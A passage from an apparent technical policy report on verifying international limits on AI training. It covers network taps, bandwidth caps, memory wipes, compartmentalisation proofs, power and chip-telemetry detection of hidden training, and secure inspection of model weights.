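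If a model searches the web during an attempt, the same search may return something else a month later. The operator therefore has to record every response from an outside tool, so that the verifier can give the model the same response instead of repeating the search. This shows whether the model would have continued as recorded, but not whether the response was genuine. If the tool is a program in a closed test environment, the operator can preserve the environment and the verifier can run the program again.

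The operator must also preserve the exact scoring program. When this program runs tests on code or checks the answer to a mathematical problem, the verifier can repeat the scoring. When another trained model produces the scores, that model needs its own training record. Some methods also compare the model being trained with an older, frozen version, which the record must identify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can decide the score.

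The experiments with OVIG and Training Witnesses did not include reinforcement learning, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well these methods would work at this stage. An agreement could still require operators to keep the attempts, tool responses and scoring programs from the start. Inspectors could repeat the scoring with existing methods, then use the same records to check the attempts and updates once better methods are available.

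## Detecting undeclared training from network traffic

Repeating parts of the recorded training can show that a declared run is genuine, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared run elsewhere in the same building. That second run would still produce network traffic. Chips that train a model together exchange huge updates, and an operator who trains a model in secret will eventually want to send the weights, or at least the model's answers, out of the building. A verifier can record this traffic or restrict it so tightly that training becomes impractically slow.

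### Why training needs more traffic than inference

In a large run, each group of chips usually holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of every step, the groups combine their gradients so that all copies receive the same update. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by MIRI, estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 TB. If a step takes ten seconds and each group sends and receives a full set, the group's links carry about 270 GB per second.

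Copies of a model that answer questions don't have to exchange results with each other. A group of 72 chips that handles 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, at 2 bytes per token, exchanges only about 1.4 MB per second with the outside, nearly 200,000 times less than in training.

The contrast in traffic between training a model and running it is much weaker inside a group of chips that share one copy of a large model. These chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other in both cases. A verifier therefore learns most from the cables between groups and from those that leave the site.

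### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the site boundary

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. The design by Cankaya and colleagues puts a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication, so inspectors would also have to make sure the building has no other connection.

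The traffic passes through a gateway device, and the check has four steps:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because the operator could hide messages in them. The replacement values come from a digital coin flip. The operator and the verifier each commit to a random number, reveal it and combine the two, so neither can choose the result.
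2. The device holds packets back for some milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the pauses between packets could also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator delivers the matching prompts and answers to an isolated facility, which runs the model again and rebuilds the packets. Their hash must equal the one on file.

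Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, so rival states avoid the difficult task of manufacturing a chip they would both trust. A passive splitter diverts part of the light in the verifier's fibre to the operator, who can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves the building. A second splitter lets the verifier check the operator's own equipment on that line.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable, as it does with chips and training segments. A few thousand challenges will very probably expose an operator that has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, however much traffic there is.

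Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the least efficient format in common use, which wraps each token in about 200 bytes of text, so the site sends out 40 GB per second. Over a year, the operator would have to keep about 1,260 PB of traffic and the verifier 200 PB of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Packing more tokens into each message and compressing the files could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

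Hashing packets in larger groups also protects the operator. A single token would be easy to guess from its hash, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Hashing 100 packets together makes guessing infeasible and reduces the verifier's archive from 200 PB to 2 PB.

The taps do not detect training directly, so an operator could still train a model in secret on the monitored chips. But if it openly sent out the weights, this would create hashes that no declared work explains. It also could not use the new model to answer customers, because the declared model would give different answers when the facility repeated the work. To rule out the training itself, the verifier would also need compute accounting, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other methods, including taps inside the data centre.

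Boundary taps let a permitted training run continue, with training data entering, checkpoints leaving, and the verifier receiving hashes of both. However, the published storage estimates cover only inference. The verifier would also have to rerun parts of the declared training to learn how many chip-hours it can subtract for that training.

### The hidden channel that remains

Rounding differences can change which token a model picks next, so a check that tolerates them lets a dishonest operator encode a message by choosing among answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a good check still lets through about 0.1 bit per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte of weights in under three days.

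This worst case assumes that every chip serves customers at full speed and that the operator controls all the answers. The chips therefore could not leak at this rate while training. But an operator could finish the training first and leak the result afterwards, so the verifier cannot ignore the channel.

The best remedy is to reproduce the answers exactly. The method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* also records one integer per forward pass, the number of requests the chip processed at once. The operator can then no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

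Other channels carry much less data. For example, an operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment when each answer breaks off. A cluster of 200,000 chips should have about 96 genuine failures a day, and faking failures at that rate would carry only about a kilobit a day. Cankaya's separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the total at around 100 bits per second once countermeasures are in place. Sending a terabyte would then take about 2,500 years. The total depends heavily on exact repetition and the other countermeasures, as the gap between this figure and 40 megabits per second shows. Cankaya says the estimate still needs to be tested on real traffic, and calls this the most important unknown in judging whether boundary taps are enough by themselves.

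The design also doesn't limit hidden messages sent into the data centre, because users can type whatever they like. It doesn't stop radio signals or signals over the power lines either, so physical security would have to. Nobody has built the complete device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need only a few months for a demonstration.

### Taps inside the data centre

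Taps between the chips would catch training while it happens. They are harder to build because these links carry far more data and tolerate almost no delay. Cankaya compares the possible positions:

| Position of the taps | What they capture | What they miss | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Prompts, answers, and any data or weights that enter or leave | Everything that stays inside | Under 0.01% |
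| Links to storage | Datasets read, models loaded, checkpoints saved | Direct exchanges between chips | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips, servers and racks | Random samples of gradients and other intermediate results | Traffic that stays below the tapped level | 0.2–1.5% |

Storage taps at xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, would cost between $28 million and $47 million, and taps on the optical links between chips would cost between $19 million and $140 million. Boundary taps would cost less than $1 million even if the site had a hundred times as much outside traffic as Cankaya expects.

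Boundary taps are the obvious place to start. Similar hardware has long been used in finance, and the German stock exchange records every trade with dozens of such devices. The taps can be simple enough to inspect if separate machines analyze the traffic, as in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

Storage taps would be especially useful in an agreement that relies on checkpoints. They could hash and time-stamp each checkpoint as the chips save it. The operator would later have to deliver a file that matches the hash, and a checkpoint that appears in the traffic but not in the declared record would point to a second run. Hashing all storage traffic looks affordable, but engineers still have to determine whether the optical links have enough light to spare for a splitter.

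Hashing everything that passes between chips is unrealistic, because the operator could never store the original data. Cankaya suggests that taps could take random samples and store them themselves. The verifier would then look for gradients that no declared run explains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that, as of November 2026, no published design hashed or committed to such data as it travelled between chips.

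Hardware trends are making this harder. Manufacturers connect more and more chips within a rack by copper cable, and electrical signals, unlike light, can't be split passively. A copper tap needs the chip or cable vendor's cooperation and at least a year of work before production. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into a single unit, so a frontier training run could finish inside one unit without sending any traffic through a tap between units.

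Taps inside the data centre, like those at its boundary, record traffic without restricting it, so they are compatible with permitted training. The operator has to declare the run and account for the samples.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A cheaper option is to cap the speed of the links, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. The verifier then needs to know only how much data passes, not what it contains.

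Suppose that an update takes up a trillion bytes, about one byte per weight for a model with a trillion parameters, and that the cap is 10 MB per second:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

If a training step normally takes ten seconds and ends with such an exchange, the cap makes the step about 10,000 times slower. A thousand steps would take more than three years, and large runs need many thousands.

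Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When the servers trained language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, the link between them carried 2 to 3 GB per second. When they ran a 70-billion-parameter model to answer questions, traffic averaged about 10 kB per second. Generating images produced bursts of up to 700 kB per second, and generating video produced less because each clip takes a long time to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore propose a limit of 1 MB per second for their set-up.

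Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, and would at any realistic site. At 1 MB per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to arrive. The verifier could allow rare bursts, but a safer solution is to keep approved models on a server it trusts and allow fast loading only from that server.

The experiment shows a large gap on four chips with small models. It provides little evidence about security, because the monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, where anyone with access could falsify the readings. The monitor also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, so the researchers added an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. A hard cap does not have this sampling weakness. The engineering firm Amodo Design has prototyped one that works on each tray of chips and runs on separate network processors. Sarbakysh and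 Moskvin note that the firm has also prototyped physical taps.

Bandwidth caps are suitable only for chips on which large-scale training is banned, because they would also block permitted runs. An agreement that allowed some training could exempt one part of a data centre from the caps and require heavy use of network taps there instead. The verifier would then have to make sure that no fast cable connected that part to the rest.

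### Low-communication training

Researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, mainly so that chips in different places can train one model together. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups only occasionally exchange and average their changes to the model's weights. The best-known method, DiLoCo, may go hundreds of steps between exchanges.

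In the example above, an operator who exchanged updates only every 500 steps would compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges. Each transfer would still take 100,000 seconds, so training would be about 21 times slower than normal, rather than 10,000 times. If the operator could also compress the update tenfold without harming the model, training would be only three times slower. A cap that would make ordinary training impractical may therefore be much less of an obstacle to an operator who is willing to change the training method.

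Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still triggered their alarm because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. Under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, sending the 100 GB would have taken more than a day, compared with nearly four months for the original 10 TB. They do not know whether someone could complete a dangerous run with substantially less traffic than this.

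These methods have drawbacks. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined update less useful, and each group needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model and its optimizer state. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* makes use of this memory requirement. It proposes dividing a data centre into pods just large enough to run current frontier models, such as one rack of 72 chips for a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times as large would take the memory of 36 to 71 such pods.

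An operator could try to spread one copy of the model over many pods, but each pod would have to send its results to the specific pod holding the next part. Lucid therefore adds a router that assigns every request to a random pod. With each pod capped at 1 gigabit per second, it estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal, and probably between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many. Its reference run normally takes three months on about 32,000 chips, so with 350 times the chip-hours, the same chips would need nearly 90 years.

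These estimates are tentative because an AI research tool produced the analysis and, when it was published, Lucid had not built the system or let anyone attack it. The estimates also fall in proportion as the cap rises, so a limit of 10 gigabits per second would reduce the minimum to 35. Most importantly, the memory barrier protects only against models larger than those the pods are built to run. The design could help freeze the size of frontier models, but it is poorly suited to enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which training a much smaller model can exceed.

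In return, the verifier doesn't need to see weights or users' messages, or repeat any computation. The operator bears most of the inconvenience, because its pods could only run inference. A model's web searches and programs would have to run elsewhere, with the results sent back as new requests.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem for any cap. The capped chips can generate the attempts while a smaller uncapped cluster updates the weights and sends them back. At 10 MB per second, sending back a trillion bytes would again take more than a day, so limiting incoming traffic as well helps. But a LoRA update, which covers only a small set of added weights, would arrive in 17 minutes if it were a hundredth of the size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA and warn that the limits may not work against them. Ansari expects the general problem to grow because training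 and inference may become more alike as the technology develops.

### Wiping the chips' memory

Even with a cap on network traffic, a group of chips could train by itself for weeks and store the changes to the model. Regular memory wipes would delete those changes, and the chips would have to restart from an approved model after each wipe.

It is difficult to prove that the operator has erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the verifier sends a short random seed and the machine fills its memory with values computed from that seed. Each value depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows only about a millisecond for each answer. In Amodo's test, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly must therefore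 have stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Based on those measurements, it estimated that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without disks and could take more than 24 hours with 15 TB of disk storage. The test disk was rated at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 MB per second once its fast cache was full. These estimates are early, and Amodo has already corrected the first version, which left out part of the security requirement.

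A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take 3 per cent of the chips' time, which an operator might accept, but a 24-hour wipe would take all of it. It is probably more practical to move the disks out of the machines and put them behind taps. With a cap of 10 MB per second and a daily wipe, a group could send out at most 864 GB between wipes, so it could not send the whole trillion-byte update from the earlier example.

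The machine has to keep a minimal operating system and its drivers in memory during the wipe. Amodo thinks it can reduce this to less than 1 GiB, but network switches and other devices have memory too. All the machines would also have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data between them.

Wipes suit a period in which all large training is banned. A permitted run could continue after a wipe only by saving its latest checkpoint elsewhere and reloading it. The verifier would have to check every such checkpoint, because the wipe is meant to prevent new weights from being loaded.

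### Workloads too small to contain training

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, look for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have, which they call compartmentalisation. Roughly, a data centre has this property if its operator can divide all the data that leaves it into small outputs and reproduce each one from fixed code and weights, using limited amounts of input data and computation.

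An answer to a very long prompt of a million tokens depends on about 2 MB of input, while a model trained on a trillion tokens depends on 2 TB, a million times as much. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes about six, so producing the trained model takes about three million times as much computation as reading the prompt. Even if an agreement set the limits on input and computation at a hundred times what the longest prompt needs, the trained model would exceed both by a factor of at least 10,000.

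An operator might split the training into portions that each stay within the limits. But each portion has to start from the weights and optimizer state at the end of the previous one. These are not among the fixed files, so they count as input. For a trillion-parameter model, they total about 14 TB, seven million times the size of the long prompt.

The operator would demonstrate all this through a protocol that hides its confidential information. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass while running frontier training, even with an algorithm designed to do so. If they are right, the limits solve a problem that caps do not, because they are based on what training has to produce rather than on how today's methods communicate. The verifier would also not have to read the operator's code to decide whether it trains a model.

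The argument is recent and, like the other methods, depends on capturing all traffic. It also applies only to the data centre under inspection. The attempts that a model generates for reinforcement learning are small, separate outputs that would pass the test, so hidden chips elsewhere could still train on them. A permitted frontier run would fail the test by design, so the operator would have to carry it out on exempted chips, where the verifier could follow it with network taps and repeated segments of the run.

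## Detecting training from power use and chip telemetry

To monitor network traffic, a verifier has to fit devices to many cables. It could also measure electricity, which every chip needs and which enters a data centre through relatively few lines. The chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory use, which engineers call telemetry. Five studies from 2026 examine how much a verifier can learn about hidden training from such data.

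### The rhythm of a training run

Chips that train a model together work in lockstep, so their power use rises together while they compute and falls while they exchange gradients. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the swings of thousands of chips therefore don't average out. The combined fluctuation of 10,000 chips in lockstep is 10,000 times that of one chip, whereas it would be only about 100 times if they fluctuated independently.

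These swings are big enough to worry grid engineers. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes hardware for smoothing them, a large cluster's power draw may drop by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds.

### Finding the rhythm in a site's power supply

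Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a data centre where one large job, either training or inference, takes 90 per cent of the AI load and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Inference has no steady rhythm because user requests start and finish at different times and the software regroups them at every step.

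The simulated training follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which each training step lasts about a second and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Ko and Zhu based these values on published measurements but had no public data from a large site to test the model against. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with real measurements.

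A slow or overheating chip delays all the others, so the rhythm drifts. The detector has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies in each. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (1/36) × (Σ ln(Sⱼ / Mⱼ) − J)

Here Sⱼ is the strength of the oscillation at the chosen frequency in frame j, Mⱼ is the median strength across the frequencies, and J is the total number of frequency steps the path moves. A strong, slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score. Random fluctuations would score lower because the path would have to jump between frequencies to follow them.

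At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window, the detector caught 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised training, depending on how far the rhythm drifted. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, each meter still raises about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1/(2√p). A p of 1 per cent multiplies the total by 5, and a p of 50 per cent shrinks it by about 30 per cent. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, so five consecutive windows with a p of 1 per cent are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run,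 this test raised three false alarms.

The detector searches only for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and some large runs are slower. Judging by its checkpoint times, Reflection's Beam model took about 4.8 seconds per step, and the Meta system that saves every 100 steps took about 18 seconds. Sharp swings produce weaker oscillations at multiples of their frequency, which might expose a slow run, but the simulations did not test this. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

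### Readings from individual chips

Sensors closer to the chips can pick up more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips working together. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, learned to separate training from everything else.

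The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time but mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, a chip doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine results from several windows here too. When the researchers left one type of chip out of the data the program learned from, it still classified ordinary work on that type with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy.

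The main problem is that an operator who controls the software can report invented readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware that signs genuine readings, which chips do not yet have. An independent meter can partly check the telemetry. On one desktop computer, they compared the telemetry with readings at the wall socket. The parts of the computer other than the AI chip used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises, because those kept the main processor busy.

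A verifier that uses its own sensor does not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

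The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for data from memory and briefly draws less power. Accuracy was still almost 95 per cent at 38,000 readings a second, so a slower probe would be enough, though it would still need to take readings thousands of times as often as a site meter.

### What it costs to hide

All three studies also tested disguised training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of 46 settings, their detector still caught at least 95 per cent of the five-minute windows. Only disguises that made the steps very irregular did much better. They tested the strongest of these in two versions:

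| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught | All within six hours | 87% within a day |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |

Version B is clearly better for the operator. With improved settings, its cost fell to 81 per cent, and nearly all the runs that went undetected on the first day would have stayed undetected however long this test continued. The costs come from training a model with only 30 million parameters, so they may differ for a frontier model.

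Whether the extra compute deters an operator depends on the size of the forbidden run. In the earlier example, an operator with 100,000 H100s needed 390 of them for a month to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly doubling the compute would raise this to about 750 chips, still less than 1 per cent of the fleet. The extra compute would be a much greater obstacle to a run that already needed most of the operator's chips.

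The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Their program caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises, even when it had not learned from that disguise. Under the fourth, which combined inference with LoRA fine-tuning, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that detects the dip during a weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the program would detect training under unfamiliar ones.

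LoRA was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari. Their program detected an average of 92 per cent of training across 20 families of unfamiliar disguises, but only 43 per cent when the evader used LoRA and knew how an earlier version of the program worked. Once the program had learned from examples of each disguise, it detected all of them. These weaknesses matter most for limits on post-training, such as MIRI's, because LoRA modifies an existing model.

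### Learning only the declared work

A verifier cannot collect examples of every way training might be disguised in future. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the permitted work instead and investigating anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe on an H200 running a small model (168 million parameters). The detection program learned three declared activities: reading prompts, generating answers and idling.

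The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a continuous test on a separate day, it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time, so the rate on a busy chip could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

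The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. The program learns what declared work looks like from some of them, and others are used to set the threshold for an alarm. When idle time was missing from both sets, the alarm was on during 99.97 per cent of idle time, a mistake inspectors would soon notice. When idle time was missing only from the recordings used for learning, the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so nothing would have alerted inspectors to the failure.

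An operator could also make the alarm miss hidden training, without any sign of a fault, by training while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. When training made up about 5 per cent of those recordings, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero. Inspectors should therefore witness the recordings and occasionally run known training to test the alarm. The test must resemble the kind of hidden training they want to catch, because ordinary training still set off the alarm almost every time with the contaminated recordings and would have given false reassurance.

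### Why a power meter cannot count operations

An agreement that limits FLOP also needs evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why a power meter alone provides little. They describe a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power the chip uses for everything else. The meter measures only P, and r varies widely with the number format, the data and the voltage. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even within a single 16-bit format, r ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. A little expensive work can therefore use as much power as a lot of cheap work.

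To calculate how much work could go unnoticed, they let h be the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. They measure hidden work in multiples of the declared-format operations the chip could carry out in the whole period. It has to stay within both an energy limit and a time limit:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The first term covers uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work. Dividing by 0.51, the lowest measured energy use per hidden operation, converts that energy into operations. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about P₀, and the 2 allows for hidden work in an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. As h grows, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. Both equal 1.16 at h = 0.42, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's normal capacity.

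This bound may be too high, because it combines several extremes that might not be possible at the same time. But the researchers also compared real runs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the dishonest run hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. More information lowers the bound, with each row here adding to the ones above:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work the meter cannot rule out |
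|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip is in use throughout, so its P₀ cannot be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and where its data is stored. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1, and no secure method of measuring clock speed is ready for use.

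Even a bound of 0.059 leaves a lot of computing unaccounted for at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to many chips, but if the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the uncertainty would equal the output of 5,900 chips. At full speed, that many chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A verifier would still need re-running and network taps to account for this computing.

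### From one chip to a site with many jobs

The three kinds of sensor differ in what they require and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them:

| Sensor | What it needs | What the verifier must trust | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's supply | At least two readings a second | Its own meter and seals | Simulated data centre |
| Current probe at the chip | Access to every monitored chip | Its own probe and seals | One H200 in each study |
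| Chip telemetry | No extra sensors, but protected hardware | The chip's firmware and the software that sends the readings | Nine Nvidia types, up to eight chips together |

Results from one laboratory may not carry over even to another chip of the same type. Kimpson trained programs on the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and applied them to the new H200 data. The version trained with examples of disguised training wrongly classified all prompt reading as training, while the version trained without them completely missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in equipment probably explain part of this, but treaty inspectors would face such differences too.

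Scale is another problem at a real site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 AI chips and a 150-megawatt supply. Its five buildings have 60 main switchboards, so a meter on each switchboard would cover about 1,400 chips, while current probes would have to cover all 83,000. The verifier should also bring its own meters, because the power supplies in the racks consistently overestimate power use, even when nobody is cheating.

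A hidden run on a thousand chips behind one switchboard would dominate the reading there. If the operator spread it over all 60, it would account for only about 1 per cent of each reading, and the simulations never tested a share below 20 per cent. Comparing the meters might help, since every part of the run has the same rhythm. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed such a comparison for grid operators. With N meters and an equal correlation ρ between each pair, their index is

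(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The measure is 1/N when the N loads are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together. The method worked in a simulated grid with three AI data centres, but finding a 1 per cent share within a site is much harder.

Batteries or other smoothing equipment could remove the rhythm in power use before it reaches the meter, and an honest operator may install them to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between this equipment and the chips, or on the equipment itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

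In further simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection programs misclassified five kinds of non-training load as training at least 97 per cent of the time. These included a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training, and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. Permitted fine-tuning would also set off the detection programs.

### Responding to an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could first ask the operator which declared job was running, then re-run part of that job, check the network taps for the same period, or fit electric-current probes to the racks. If the operator could not explain the reading, the agency would have good grounds for an inspection. A rule like MIRI's would also let it order the chips switched off until the operator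 resolved the doubt.

Power data cannot prove that anyone trained a model. A program that carries out every step of training but discards the updated weights draws the same power as real training. Detecting a training rhythm in the power draw also doesn't show which model the chips were training or how many FLOP the run used. The lack of an alarm is even weaker evidence that no training took place, because disguised runs have gone undetected through a full day of monitoring.

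Where an agreement permits training, the verifier expects to find the rhythm and can use it to check the operator's records. The step times in the training transcript should match the rhythm in the metered power. According to *EasyRider*, power can also drop when a cluster saves a checkpoint or restarts, so inspectors could compare the times of those drops with the log. None of the five studies tested these checks, but they could expose an operator that claimed a run had lasted several weeks longer than it did, unless another run with the same step time was using the cluster during the extra weeks.

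## Examining weights without leaking them

Power meters and network taps can support an operator's account of a run, but inspectors need the weights to test the model itself. Anyone who holds the weights can copy the model. Because a thief leaves the original in place, the owner may never notice the theft, and there is no reliable way to recover every copy, even under a treaty.

A new agency that collected checkpoints from many countries would be a very valuable target, and it would be unlikely to start out better protected than existing data centres and AI laboratories. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report which found that neither could stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a similar finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand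 sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries.

### Four ways to arrange the tests

Inspectors could test a model in four settings:

| Setting | Who could steal | Who could cheat | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own machines | The operator could copy the tests; the verifier sees only answers | The operator, by running a weaker model or altering results | The verifier must trust the operator's machines |
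| A jointly watched room at the operator's site | The verifier, if its equipment can send out hidden messages | The operator, by loading a different model | Each side trusts its own computer, and both trust the walls and guards |
| An international facility | Staff, the host state or outside hackers, who could take many states' models at once | The operator, by sending a different model, or staff who alter results | Both sides must trust the host, the staff and the transport |
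| Encrypted execution on chips that report what they run | Anyone who can break the chip's protection | Anyone who can make the chip sign a false report | Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and design |

Testing on the operator's machines protects the weights most but gives inspectors the weakest evidence. The inspectors send questions and receive answers, but cannot tell which model produced them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes the same problem in commercial audits, where behavioural tests cannot show that a provider is running the model it agreed to fine-tune. The operator also sees the test questions and can train its next model on them.

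In a room that both sides watch, inspectors can compute their own hash of the weights and compare it with the operator's earlier commitment. The weights never leave the building, but the inspectors' equipment reads them, so the operator needs to be sure that this equipment cannot send anything out.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, and where neither can see the other's data. The parties would only have to secure one building, but the weights would have to travel there, and if the agreement collapsed, the host state might end up with everyone's models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes running the tests at the operator's site so that not even encrypted secrets leave it, but concedes that every additional room is another place that could leak. For a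 first agreement between two states with a limited number of large sites, rooms at those sites seem the better choice.

A verifier can also have some control over a model without ever seeing its weights. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that encrypts a finished model so that the operator cannot use it until the verifier releases a key. After months of training, the operator would want to settle any open questions quickly. But the verifier could abuse this power, because the operator would have to train the model again if the two sides never agreed.

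### Chips that report what they run

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, where encryption is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading the memory. The processor also signs an attestation, a report listing the hashes of the firmware and software it has loaded. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model arrives encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after checking the attestation. Anthropic describes a similar technique as part of its effort to protect Claude's weights.

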